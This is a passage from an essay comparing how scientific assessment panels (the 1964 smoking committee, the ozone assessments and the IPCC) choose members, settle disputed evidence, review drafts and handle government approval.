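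The committee still had access to the specialists it had excluded. The acknowledgements in the U.S. Public Health Service's report list Richard Doll and Cuyler Hammond, who had led two of the major studies linking smoking to lung cancer. They also list Joseph Berkson and Clarence Little, two of the best-known sceptics, and six cigarette manufacturers. Specialists on both sides could supply data and criticism, but only the ten members decided what to conclude. The committee therefore kept much of the specialists' knowledge, but its members had to learn enough to judge between experts who disagreed.

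The argument for the exclusion is that it made it harder for the tobacco companies to dismiss the committee's report. They had brushed aside earlier reviews by people who knew the subject well. They could not easily accuse this committee of having made up its mind in advance, because its members had no published views on smoking and the Tobacco Institute had been free to reject any of them. Hamill was later proud that, for the first time, the companies could not persuasively challenge the facts behind a report on smoking. But he had picked the committee himself, and it also had a government sponsor and far more evidence than earlier groups, so the selection rule was only part of the reason for its success.

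The rule also suited smoking better than it would many other subjects. The main skills the committee needed, such as statistics, pathology and pharmacology, were common among people who had never studied cigarettes. An ozone panel that excluded everyone with a published view on ozone depletion would lose most of the people able to check an atmospheric model. The ozone panels and the IPCC therefore recruit active researchers, who may assess their own papers. The two AI panels have also accepted people with known opinions. Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, so the 1962 rule would have barred him from chairing or co-chairing either panel.

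### A veto or a seat

The tobacco industry could reject candidates for the 1964 committee but had no seat on it. Scientists from the CFC makers could help write the assessments, but the companies had no comparable right to reject other authors.

A veto appeals to an organiser who needs a hostile party to accept the result, because the party gives up some of its right to complain later. But the party may use the veto to remove the most capable critics. Nominators may also avoid proposing such critics in the first place, and the record of vetoed names would not show that caution. A couple in Minnesota shared Rutstein's suspicions, and in November 1962 they wrote to Terry to ask how a committee could be unbiased if the tobacco industry had supplied some of the names. The veto may have made the committee more legitimate to the industry but less so to part of the public.

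Including company scientists gives a panel information that it might not get otherwise, but an author with a stake in the findings can influence the wording directly. An industry can also supply information without a seat on the panel, as the tobacco companies did. Guthrie described their answers to the committee's questions as very comprehensive, except about some additives that they regarded as trade secrets. Their chemists gave what details they could so that the committee could judge whether the basic ingredients were hazardous. A panel that gets its information this way depends on what a company chooses to reveal, whereas a company scientist on the panel may know what is missing.

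The IPCC has to consider governments' commercial interests as well as companies'. An employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre are helping to write the Seventh Assessment. A conflict-of-interest review can assess each person's circumstances, but it cannot remove an oil-exporting state's interest in the report. That state also helps to elect the Bureau.

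### Ten members or several hundred

One Aramco employee among 664 experts has limited influence, but one unsuitable member of the 1964 committee would have been a tenth of it. Small committees therefore need more careful vetting, and their size makes that vetting possible. Hamill visited the nominees at their universities over several weeks, discussed how they would evaluate the evidence, and considered how they would work together. The IPCC's Bureau could not have done this with 3,771 people.

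A small committee also makes responsibility clear. Each of the ten members took charge of at least one area and agreed before joining that the committee had to approve the final report unanimously, so each put their reputation behind all of it. In an assessment with hundreds of authors, most answer only for the chapter they worked on.

A small committee knows about fewer subjects and is less representative. The ten American men on the committee for the 1964 report to the Surgeon General could credibly assess what cigarettes did to the human body, and 155 consultants helped them with subjects they did not know. Counting the consultants, about 165 people worked on the report, not far short of the 230 who contributed to the 2022 ozone assessment. But consultants with no say in a committee's conclusions do not make it more representative. Representation mattered less for a report to one country's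 Surgeon General than it does for the IPCC, which has 195 member governments.

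## How a panel turns disputed evidence into an agreed finding

### Deciding what counts as a cause

Before the 1964 committee could report that smoking caused a disease, its ten members had to agree on what evidence would show this. For infectious diseases, doctors relied on Koch's postulates, a set of tests from the late nineteenth century that required an investigator to find the microbe in every case of the disease, grow it in a pure culture, and produce the disease by infecting a healthy host with it. Smoking could not meet these tests, because some people with lung cancer have never smoked and nobody may deliberately give a healthy person cancer. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the tobacco industry had for years cited the postulates as proof that smoking did not cause disease.

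Peter Hamill, the committee's medical coordinator, spent three days on the problem in June 1963 at Saratoga Springs, New York, with the committee's epidemiologist, Leonard Schuman, and two outside specialists. At their last dinner, one of the specialists, the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones, wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of a pack of Lucky Strikes. The others added a fifth, and the full committee later debated the list and adopted it unanimously.

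The criteria apply once researchers have found a statistical association between an exposure and a disease. The committee held that statistics alone could not prove that such an association was causal, and that no single criterion was enough. The evidence for lung cancer under each criterion was as follows.

*Consistency* means that different investigators, working in different circumstances, find the same association. Since 1939 researchers had done 29 retrospective studies of lung cancer, which compare the past habits of patients with those of other people. The committee also had seven prospective studies, which record people's habits first and then count deaths, and all seven found more lung cancer among smokers. Two studies of tobacco workers had found no excess deaths, but the committee rejected them because both studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes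 people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked.

*Strength* is the size of the association. The prospective studies recorded 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers, compared with about 170 expected at non-smokers' death rates. The ratio of the two, called the mortality ratio, was 10.8 overall and ranged from 4.9 to 20.2 in individual studies.

*Specificity* means that the exposure is linked to one particular disease. This was the weakest part of the case because, as Joseph Berkson had objected, smokers also died more often of many other diseases. The committee answered that the mortality ratio was much higher for lung cancer than for the others, which included bronchitis and emphysema (6.1), oral cancer (4.1), and stomach and duodenal ulcers (2.8).

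*Temporal relationship* means that the exposure comes before the disease. Most smokers start young and lung cancer appears late, so the committee judged that the evidence met this condition "at least superficially".

*Coherence* means that the association fits what else is known about the disease. American lung cancer deaths rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962, after cigarette smoking had spread. Men smoked more than women and died of lung cancer more often. Almost every study with adequate data found that risk rose with the amount smoked. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach had examined lung tissue from smokers and non-smokers and found more abnormal cells in those who had smoked more. Ten attempts to produce lung tumours in animals with tobacco tar had failed or given unclear results, but the committee did not regard this gap as decisive.

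The committee adopted these criteria before it reached its verdict on lung cancer in October 1963, and epidemiologists often call them "pre-stated". But by June the members had been studying the evidence for seven months, and several of them had heard Auerbach present his results in May. The group at Saratoga Springs also tried the criteria on smoking and lung cancer before recommending them. A sceptic could therefore suspect the committee of choosing criteria that the link between smoking and lung cancer was sure to meet.

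The other cancers are a better test of whether the rules constrained the committee. The table gives the mortality ratios from the 1964 report and odds ratios that *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* calculated decades later by pooling the retrospective studies. These odds ratios compare the odds of being a smoker among patients with the odds among people without the disease.

| Cancer | Mortality ratio, prospective studies | Odds ratio, retrospective studies | Did the committee call smoking a cause? |
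| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 10.8 | 5.43 | Yes, in men |
| Larynx | 5.4 | 4.52 | Yes, in men |
| Oesophagus | 3.4 | 2.38 | No |
| Bladder | 1.9 | 2.28 | No |

The verdicts follow the strength of the association and the evidence from human tissue, which the committee cited only for the first two cancers. Consistency mattered less. All the retrospective studies of oesophageal and bladder cancer were positive, while three of the seven prospective studies of laryngeal cancer found no clear effect. The committee mentioned specificity and timing only for lung cancer. The members evidently used the criteria as an aid to judgement, and applying the list mechanically would not have produced their verdicts.

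Even so, the list made the verdicts easier to examine. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians had blamed smoking for lung cancer but no other cancer. Because it cited no explicit criteria, readers can't easily tell why it disagreed with the American committee about the larynx. The committee's caution also had a downside, since researchers have now clearly linked all four cancers to smoking.

### The dispute over the cancer chapter

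Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, was responsible for the cancer chapter. Donald Shopland, a member of the committee's staff, told the Cancer History Project that Burdette's drafts put too much emphasis on genetic and constitutional factors and too little on the studies of smokers. Burdette had reasons to consider genetics. At the May meeting, he asked experts why smoking could produce lung cancer easily in people but only with great difficulty in animals. Ronald Fisher had also suggested that inherited differences might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

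A simple calculation, based on reasoning in a 1959 review by epidemiologists and statisticians, shows how much Fisher's idea would have to explain. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden gene causes all lung cancer. Smokers could then have 10.8 times the non-smokers' death rate only if the gene were 10.8 times as common among them. If 5 percent of non-smokers carried it, 54 percent of smokers would have to. If the gene caused only some of the cancers, the difference would have to be larger. Nobody had found a gene distributed like this, although the calculation could not prove that none existed.

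William Cochran, the committee's statistician, looked for other differences between smokers and non-smokers. At his request, Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society analyzed 37,000 people from his new study, pairing smokers with non-smokers of similar height, education, religion, drinking habits, place of residence and exposure to hazards at work. Over 22 months, 1.64 percent of the smokers died, compared with 0.88 percent of the non-smokers. The result made many rival explanations less plausible, but Hammond could not match people by genes.

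By July 1963 Burdette's chapter was well behind the others. Hamill privately asked Schuman to rewrite it, and Schuman spent his 30 days of holiday doing so at the committee's offices in Bethesda, Maryland. Shopland said the other members knew nothing about the arrangement. In early October the committee asked for more changes to Schuman's draft. Stanhope Bayne-Jones, the retired Yale dean, supervised another revision, and at the meeting of 26–27 October he took 19 pages of notes on what the members still wanted changed. Typists worked into the night to prepare a new text, which the committee approved without dissent.

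The members had also argued about whether to call smoking a "factor", a "determinant" or a "cause". They chose "cause" because people generally used that word, but explained that none of them meant it in an absolute sense. A disease could need several factors at once, they wrote, and one factor could be decisive because the others, such as genetic susceptibility, had no effect without it. They found that smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men and that its effect "outweighs all other factors".

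This wording probably helped Burdette to agree, because it left room for genes to influence which smokers fell ill. The criteria and the wording helped settle the dispute, but so did Hamill's decision to give the chapter to a different author.

### Making the ozone measurements agree

In the mid-1980s, ozone scientists had conflicting measurements of how much ozone had been lost. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in 1978, appeared to show a rapid worldwide loss. Records from ground stations, some of them decades old, showed much less. In 1986 NASA, working with WMO, UNEP and two other American agencies, convened the Ozone Trends Panel under the chemist Robert Watson. The more than 100 scientists who took part re-examined the measurements instead of choosing between the published conclusions.

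The satellite's instruments compared ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere with direct sunlight reflected off a metal plate. Years of exposure had darkened the plate. Unless analysts fully corrected for this, the direct sunlight seemed too weak and the light from the atmosphere too bright by comparison, as if less ozone had absorbed it. The darkened plate therefore caused part of the apparent ozone loss.

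The ground records contained sudden jumps because stations had recalibrated their instruments at different times. The panel could detect many of these jumps by comparing each station's readings with the satellite's as it passed overhead, because the satellite's readings drifted slowly and did not jump. The scientists could then use the corrected ground records to remove the satellite's drift.

The panel also looked for trends in individual months, whereas earlier analysts had generally looked for a single year-round trend. The chemist Sherwood Rowland and his student Neil Harris did the monthly analysis and found that the losses were concentrated in winter. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel reported in March 1988 that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2 percent in winter. The panel was more cautious about the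 cause of this northern decline, saying it might be wholly or partly due to CFCs and other trace gases.

A shared measure also helped governments compare chemicals. In the early 1980s the atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles proposed the *ozone depletion potential*, which is the total ozone loss from emitting a given mass of a chemical, divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a value of 1. The Montreal Protocol gave CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon 1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, a value of 10. Governments could multiply each chemical's tonnage by its value, add up the results and limit the total for a group of chemicals.

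The ratio was useful because scientists kept changing their estimates of the absolute damage. In 1979 the National Research Council projected that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. In 1982 it projected 5 to 9 percent, and in 1984 only 2 to 4 percent. An error in a model tends to affect its estimates for two similar chemicals in the same direction, so dividing one estimate by the other cancels much of the error. But the ratio can mislead about timing because it counts a chemical's effect over its whole life in the atmosphere. A short-lived substitute may do more of its damage in the first few years than its low value suggests.

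### Words with percentages attached

IPCC authors have to summarise thousands of findings, some based on direct measurement and others on a few disputed models. In the 2007 assessment, the three working groups described uncertainty in different ways. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common method for all three.

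Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine possible combinations. For example, they might rate agreement as high but evidence as limited if only three studies were available and all reached the same conclusion. They can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also estimate a probability, they express it with a likelihood term, normally only for findings in which they have high confidence.

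| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" for 95 to 100 percent. Confidence and likelihood measure different things. Someone who has examined a coin can have very high confidence that it is about as likely as not to land heads.

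The IPCC's statements about the cause of global warming show how such terms can record a change in the evidence. Its 1990 report said that the warming so far could be largely natural, and that a clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for at least a decade. The 1995 report concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The 2001 report used the percentage scale and called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 this became "very likely". The 2013 report called it "extremely likely" that human influence had caused more than half of the warming since 1951, and the 2021 report called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

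The claim changed across the sequence, along with the term for its likelihood. The 2001 and 2007 findings concerned greenhouse gases, while the 2013 finding covered all human influences on the climate, including pollution that cools it. The percentages also depend on judgement. For the 2007 finding, authors started from statistical studies but generally chose a weaker term than the studies alone supported, to allow for errors that the statistics did not capture.

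Readers do not always interpret terms such as "very likely" as a panel intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers tended to choose values closer to 50 percent than the official definitions, even when they could consult them. A reader may therefore take "very likely" to mean something well below 90 percent. The researchers recommended printing the numbers beside the words.

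### What a unanimous text leaves out

The 1964 committee required unanimity and allowed no minority report, so its members left out many opinions that some of them strongly supported, according to LeMaistre and colleagues. Shopland gave addiction as an example. He said most or all members wanted to call smoking addictive, but Maurice Seevers, their specialist in habit-forming drugs, insisted on the World Health Organization's criteria, under which tobacco was only habit-forming. The report described smoking as a habit, and no Surgeon General's report declared nicotine addictive until 1988.

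The committee's rule for causation also produced a cautious finding on heart disease. In the prospective studies, coronary artery disease accounted for more of the smokers' excess deaths than lung cancer did. But the disease was common among non-smokers too, so the mortality ratio was only about 1.7. The committee reported the higher death rate without calling smoking its cause, though later Surgeon General's reports did. A panel that gives great weight to the strength of an association can therefore miss a cause that kills many people by modestly raising their risk of a common disease.

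The best-known complaint of this kind about the IPCC concerns sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres between 1990 and 2100. In 2007 it projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The ranges differed in dates and statistical treatment, but a reader comparing them could easily conclude that the worst case had improved.

Meanwhile, satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up. After the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke apart in 2002, the glaciers behind it flowed faster into the sea. The models available in 2007 could not reproduce such changes. The Fourth Assessment Report therefore assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003, and labelled its range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". If the flow increased in line with temperature, it said, the upper figures would be 0.1 to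 0.2 metres higher. It did not rule out larger rises in sea level, but said too little was known to give an upper limit.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticised this treatment. It accepted that consensus had been valuable when the IPCC needed to persuade governments that climate change was real. But it argued that once governments were persuaded, they needed to know more about the extreme possibilities, and that a range omitting the least understood process could focus their attention on the wrong numbers. It called for the IPCC to give more weight to observations, expert judgement and evidence from past climates where models were inadequate, and to explain why experts disagreed.

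Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group on climate science, replied in *Science* in 2008 with several scientists who had helped write its report. They pointed out that the report had openly stated what its sea-level range excluded. This is a fair defence against the charge of hiding the risk, but a weaker defence of the presentation, because people who plan sea walls are more likely to remember "0.59 metres" than the exclusion stated in the column heading.

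*Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a *Scientific American* article by Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson (2019), explains how experts who honestly seek agreement can leave out extreme estimates. Suppose that most experts put some quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that values from 1 to 10 are possible, so the group reports that range and omits 100, even though nobody has argued that 100 is impossible.

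### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued more broadly that climate scientists tend to underestimate coming changes because their profession values restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who predicts a disaster that does not occur may look foolish or emotional, while one who predicts too little just seems careful. Their evidence included a comparison of earlier IPCC projections with later measurements, which showed that sea level had risen near the top of the projected range.

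Another example is the ozone hole over Antarctica, which no assessment had predicted before the British Antarctic Survey reported it in 1985. Models at the time included chemical reactions between gases but generally left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, for which there was little laboratory evidence. Those surface reactions turned out to drive the destruction of ozone there each spring.

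Some predictions have erred in the other direction, by overstating climate change or its effects. The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a serious exaggeration that remained after outside review. For the years from 1998 to 2012, the IPCC found that 111 of 114 model simulations had produced more surface warming than the measurements showed. That period was short and began with an unusually hot year, so the mismatch is weak evidence about long-term warming. Brysse and colleagues argue convincingly that a cautious bias exists, but they cannot show how common it is because they chose their cases rather than drawing a random sample of predictions.

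*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, draws on interviews and documents to examine assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It found that many participants felt pressure to speak with one voice, partly because they feared that governments would treat visible disagreement as an excuse for inaction. In the ice-sheet case, authors could not agree on how to estimate rapid ice loss, so they gave no number for it. The book recommends that panels stop requiring consensus and describe important disagreements openly.

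Several of the same people wrote the 2007 criticism, the 2013 article and the book, and Oppenheimer had been an IPCC author. They knew the process well, but they were testing an idea they already favoured. The three environmental cases show one way that pressure to agree could lead to an underestimate, but they cannot show what the assessments would have concluded without it. The 1964 committee's decision on addiction fits the same pattern.

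### Putting the extremes back

The IPCC had already begun to change its approach. In its 2010 guidance note, it told authors to consider unlikely outcomes with severe consequences and warned that a group may converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Its 2013 sea-level projections included an estimate for rapid changes in ice flow, and the top of the likely range for 2100 under high emissions rose to 0.98 metres. The IPCC's definition of "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the range.

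One way to estimate the rest is to ask experts separately. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) asked 22 specialists for their own probability ranges and gave more weight to those who had done better on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer, the combined range gave at least a 5 percent chance that the sea would rise by more than two metres by 2100. The experts did not have to agree on one figure, so the result still included the views of those who feared a large rise. But doing well on the test questions is an imperfect guide to who will be right about an ice sheet in 2100.

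The IPCC's 2021 report also described "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, which would have severe effects but whose probability is low or poorly known. For some of these it gave a *storyline*, a physically plausible sequence of events that did not need an assigned probability. The report's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. In its storyline for a larger rise, Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than expected, the tall ice cliffs behind them collapse, and Greenland also loses ice faster than the models project. The report concluded, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

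A storyline lets a panel agree that an outcome is possible even if its members disagree about how probable it is. But a city engineer deciding the height of a flood barrier needs some idea of the odds, and glaciologists still dispute whether the ice cliffs would collapse the way the storyline assumes.

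## How drafts are reviewed

Panels usually send their drafts for external review, in which outsiders criticise the text, because people who have spent months agreeing on a text struggle to notice its mistakes. The 1964 committee, the ozone assessments and the IPCC had very different outside reviewers, and only some of them could expect a reply to their comments.

### The 1964 committee

The committee got most of its outside advice before it had a draft. It hired specialists to write reports on particular topics, and its subcommittees used these reports and the published research to draft conclusions for the full committee to debate. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the specialists kept the rights to their reports and could publish them in journals once the committee had finished.

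Observers from five federal bodies, including the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Trade Commission, attended the early meetings, but the members later met mostly in private. Because the members wanted to argue freely, they repeatedly asked James Hundley, who chaired many of the meetings, to stop circulating the minutes to other agencies, but he ignored the requests.

In July 1963 the members decided not to meet the tobacco companies again. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had submitted nine volumes of material that the companies had chosen. After many hours of reading it and listening to a presentation, the members concluded that the material did not address their questions. The companies could still send written evidence on cigarettes and cancer in humans, but they sent none.

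Some outsiders probably saw draft chapters. In September 1963 Eugene Guthrie, the new staff director, sent the members an agenda for their October meeting. The agenda included reviews by consultants and by unnamed "sources outside and inside Public Health Service". The members were stricter about the final text, which only they and their small staff could read before publication.

Reporters tried to find out more. On 31 October the columnist Jack Anderson described the coming report in the *Washington Post*, and Hamill later judged about half of Anderson's statements correct. In November a *Newsweek* reporter and photographer got into the committee's basement workroom by accompanying a photographer from the National Institutes of Health. Guthrie ordered them out, fired the press officer who had arranged the visit, and sent Donald Shopland to the officer's home to collect his papers.

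The members reviewed every chapter at a meeting that began on 24 November 1963. They found the chapter containing their overall conclusions too weak. Stanhope Bayne-Jones rewrote that chapter, which most readers would turn to first, with help from the staff and Hundley, a senior official of the Public Health Service. The members approved the new version in December.

Before that last meeting, staff printed proofs at night in several government print shops around Washington. A guard watched each shop, and staff put the spare sheets in bags for burning. On 22 and 23 December the ten members settled their remaining differences over wording. One sentence called cigarette smoking a health hazard of sufficient importance, but they had not agreed on how to finish it. After about 20 minutes of rejected suggestions, LeMaistre proposed "warrant appropriate remedial action", and his tired colleagues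 accepted it. The report's best-known phrase therefore got very little scrutiny, and no outsider had the chance to point out that it was vague.

### The ozone assessments

The ozone assessments combine written review by outside scientists with a meeting that settles the summary. NOAA's timeline for the 2022 edition shows that authors finished their first drafts in August 2021 and outside reviewers read them that October. A second draft followed in January 2022 and a third in May. Journals had to accept every cited paper by the end of May, so no conclusion could rest on a study that had not passed a journal's own review.

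According to Our World in Data (2023), each chapter of an ozone assessment has several reviewers, and the participants in a "panel review meeting" agree on the chapters' conclusions and complete the executive summary. In July 2022 they spent five days in Geneva on the summary. The participants are scientists, and governments do not have to approve their text.

The organisers planned two rounds of external review for the 2026 edition. NOAA's timetable scheduled the first for September and October 2025. The authors met in November and December to address the comments, with help from review editors. The steering committee read the second drafts before the second external review in April 2026. The authors had to finish the chapters by 30 June, three weeks before the Geneva meeting, so that the summary writers would have them to work from.

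The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and NOAA expects to release the full assessment at the end of the year. Policymakers get the conclusions sooner this way, but until the full assessment is released, a reader who doubts a conclusion cannot check it against the chapter it summarizes.

### The IPCC

Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review an IPCC draft. Experts comment on the first draft. After the authors revise it, experts and governments comment on the second draft and an early version of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments then send written comments on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it. For the Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science, the process ran from the spring of 2019 to August 2021, including an extension during the pandemic.

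Reviewers can send tens of thousands of comments on a single volume. The authors have to consider each one and record what they did about it. They may reject a comment but should give a reason. The review editors check these answers and make sure the text reflects genuine scientific disputes. After publication, the IPCC releases the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers.

### The glacier error

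These records let readers trace the false claim about Himalayan glaciers through the review of the IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts. The chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. A careful reader could have found the problem without knowing anything about ice, because the section contradicted itself. The sentence after the prediction had the glaciers' area shrinking from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, not to zero. The same section also put their area at about three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres.

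The authors cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which reported the views of one Indian glaciologist. The area figures seem to have come from a 1996 study of all the glaciers outside the polar regions, whose author gave the year as 2350.

When the Japanese government reviewed the second draft, it asked how confident the authors were in the claim and objected to their loose use of "will". The authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in the chapter. Hayley Fowler, a British hydrologist, commented that some very large glaciers in the Karakoram, at the western end of the region, seemed to be growing, and she suggested papers about this. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version.

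The authors answered both comments, so anyone checking only for replies would have found nothing wrong. Neither reviewer said outright that the date was false. Glacier specialists were the most likely to have said so, but many were busy with the separate volume on physical science. One of them, Georg Kaser, said in 2010 that he had warned colleagues about the date in 2006.

The IPCC was also slow to correct the mistake. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that questioned the alarming claims about Himalayan glaciers, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC acknowledged the error and expressed regret in January 2010. The mistaken date was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had not approved it line by line.

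### The InterAcademy Council's inquiry

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The proposed terms of reference, set out in a secretariat note (IPCC, 2010), covered data quality control, the use of sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the handling of comments from experts and governments. A committee of twelve led by the economist Harold Shapiro met three times between May and July and invited the public to answer an online questionnaire. It published its findings on 30 August.

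PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) pointed out that the committee examined procedures and did not reassess climate science. Shapiro noted in his preface to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) that the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had found that errors in the 2007 assessment did not affect its key conclusions.

Shapiro's committee considered the review process thorough but thought the IPCC should enforce it better. Authors worked to a tight schedule and did not always consider comments carefully. The committee proposed that review editors write a summary of the most important issues reviewers raised. Authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and give no written reply to comments on spelling and style. Under this system, an editor could have insisted on a proper answer to the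 Japanese government's question, but only if the editor had recognised that the question was important.

The committee also recommended:

- clearer rules on which unpublished or non-peer-reviewed sources authors could use, and how they should evaluate them;
- stronger use of the review editors' authority;
- a plan for responding quickly to alleged errors;
- an executive committee to make decisions between the IPCC's full meetings, and an elected executive director;
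- a limit of one assessment cycle for the chair.

The IPCC's member governments considered the recommendations at meetings in October 2010 and May 2011. They created the executive committee, limited the chair to one term, adopted a procedure for investigating and correcting errors, and gave review editors fuller guidance. They did not create the post of executive director. They also excluded blogs and broadcasts as sources, and ruled that newspapers and magazines were not generally valid sources of scientific information.

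The rule on magazines would not by itself have stopped the glacier claim. The authors had cited WWF, not *New Scientist*, so somebody would still have had to look up where WWF got the date. The duty to evaluate such sources critically was therefore more useful, though doing so takes time that volunteer authors may not have.

### Open and closed review

Shapiro's committee urged the IPCC to be as transparent as possible, but the committee's own draft went through a confidential review. Twelve outside experts read it in August 2010, and the InterAcademy Council has kept the draft and the review procedure confidential "to protect the integrity of the deliberative process". The reviewers did not see the final draft before its release. Two monitors checked that the committee had considered the comments, but both sat on the InterAcademy Council's board. Reviewers may speak more frankly in private,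 but outsiders cannot see which criticisms the authors ignored, whereas they can with the glacier comments.

Open review gives more people a chance to find an error, but it does not ensure that specialists read the passages they know about. The 2007 impacts report also stated that 55 percent of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The correct figure was 26 percent, with another 29 percent at risk of flooding from rivers. The Dutch environmental agency had supplied the wrong figure, so the reviewers best placed to correct it had little reason to check it. Assigning several reviewers to each chapter, as the ozone organisers do, is a more direct way to get specialists to read the relevant passages. An open call can then add people whom the organisers overlooked.

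The 1964 committee's secrecy may have prevented a useful challenge to Maurice Seevers's view that smoking was a habit and not an addiction. If the committee had sent the chapter containing this view to several outside specialists and promised to answer their comments in writing, it would at least have had to defend the view, though the specialists might have agreed with him.

Secrecy saved time. The subcommittees' final drafts were due on 1 October 1963, and the report came out on 11 January 1964. WMO's *Executive Summary. Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) came out 14 months after its authors finished their first drafts, and the IPCC's physical science volume took more than two years from the start of its first review. Review does not explain the whole gap, because the reports also differ greatly in size and authorship. But sending a draft to outsiders twice, and answering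 them each time, takes months that the 1964 committee did not spend.

Open review also lets lobbyists press for changes. In October 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's team of journalists, obtained leaked comments on a draft of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry had asked the authors to delete phrases about the need for urgent action. The authors were free to refuse, and such requests become public when the IPCC publishes the comments after each report. The 1964 committee's closed process kept the tobacco companies away from its drafts, but it gave the members less protection from the government. Hundley, who had given them the ultimatum in May 1963, was still chairing their meetings to revise the report that October.

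## What governments may approve, change or block

### The 1964 committee

No official had the right to approve the 1964 committee's text. The ten members had joined on the Public Health Service's personal assurance that they would fully control the study. But the Service employed the staff and organised the meetings, so it could put pressure on the members without editing the text.

The clearest case came in May 1963, when Hundley told the members to finish quickly or let the Service write the report. They had not yet adopted their criteria for causation, and the cancer chapter was months from completion. The Service had already announced twice that smoking caused lung cancer, so if officials had finished the report, the tobacco companies could easily have dismissed it as a third announcement, even with ten professors' names on it.

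The members' only real power was to resign, and their threat to do so together and in public was strong. Terry could probably have replaced one member, but ten resignations would have meant a new round of nominations and vetoes with the tobacco industry, watched by reporters who knew why the first committee had quit. Hundley gave in. LeMaistre and colleagues describe this as when the committee took control of the study. The committee worked for another seven months.

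The secrecy around the finished report also limited what the government could do to it. Terry recalled that two copies reached the White House at 7:30 on the morning of publication, too late for anyone there to ask for changes. However, at least one official, Hundley, had already seen the text, because he had helped to redraft the overall conclusions.

The administration did control the release. It feared the report's effect on share prices, so it scheduled the release for a Saturday, when the stock market was closed, in a secured auditorium at the State Department. By Terry's account, staff locked the reporters in without telephones and gave them 90 minutes to read the report before he and the committee took questions.

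### The ozone assessments

Scientists also decide the wording of the ozone assessments. The parties to the Montreal Protocol exercise their control at the start, through the questions they ask. In 2019, for example, they asked for information on proposals to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, so the 2022 assessment included a chapter on how spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would affect the ozone layer.

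After publication, the panels' co-chairs present the findings to the parties and answer questions. A government that dislikes a finding can ask for more work on it or oppose the controls it seems to support, but cannot rewrite it. As a further protection, the technology and economics panel's terms of reference require members to serve as individuals and accept no instructions from governments, companies or other organisations.

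The drawback is that no government has endorsed the text. This has mattered little for ozone, because the parties have to negotiate limits on particular chemicals at their yearly meetings anyway, and the bans they agree to show what they think of the science.

### How the IPCC approves a text

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's reports, but how much depends on the part of the report. The IPCC's procedures define three kinds of agreement.

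*Approval* means that governments have discussed and agreed a text line by line. They approve the Summary for Policymakers of each working group's report this way.

*Adoption* means that governments have agreed on a text section by section. They use it for the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings.

*Acceptance* applies to the chapters, which can run to thousands of pages. Governments do not debate the wording, but acceptance means they recognise the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the subject.

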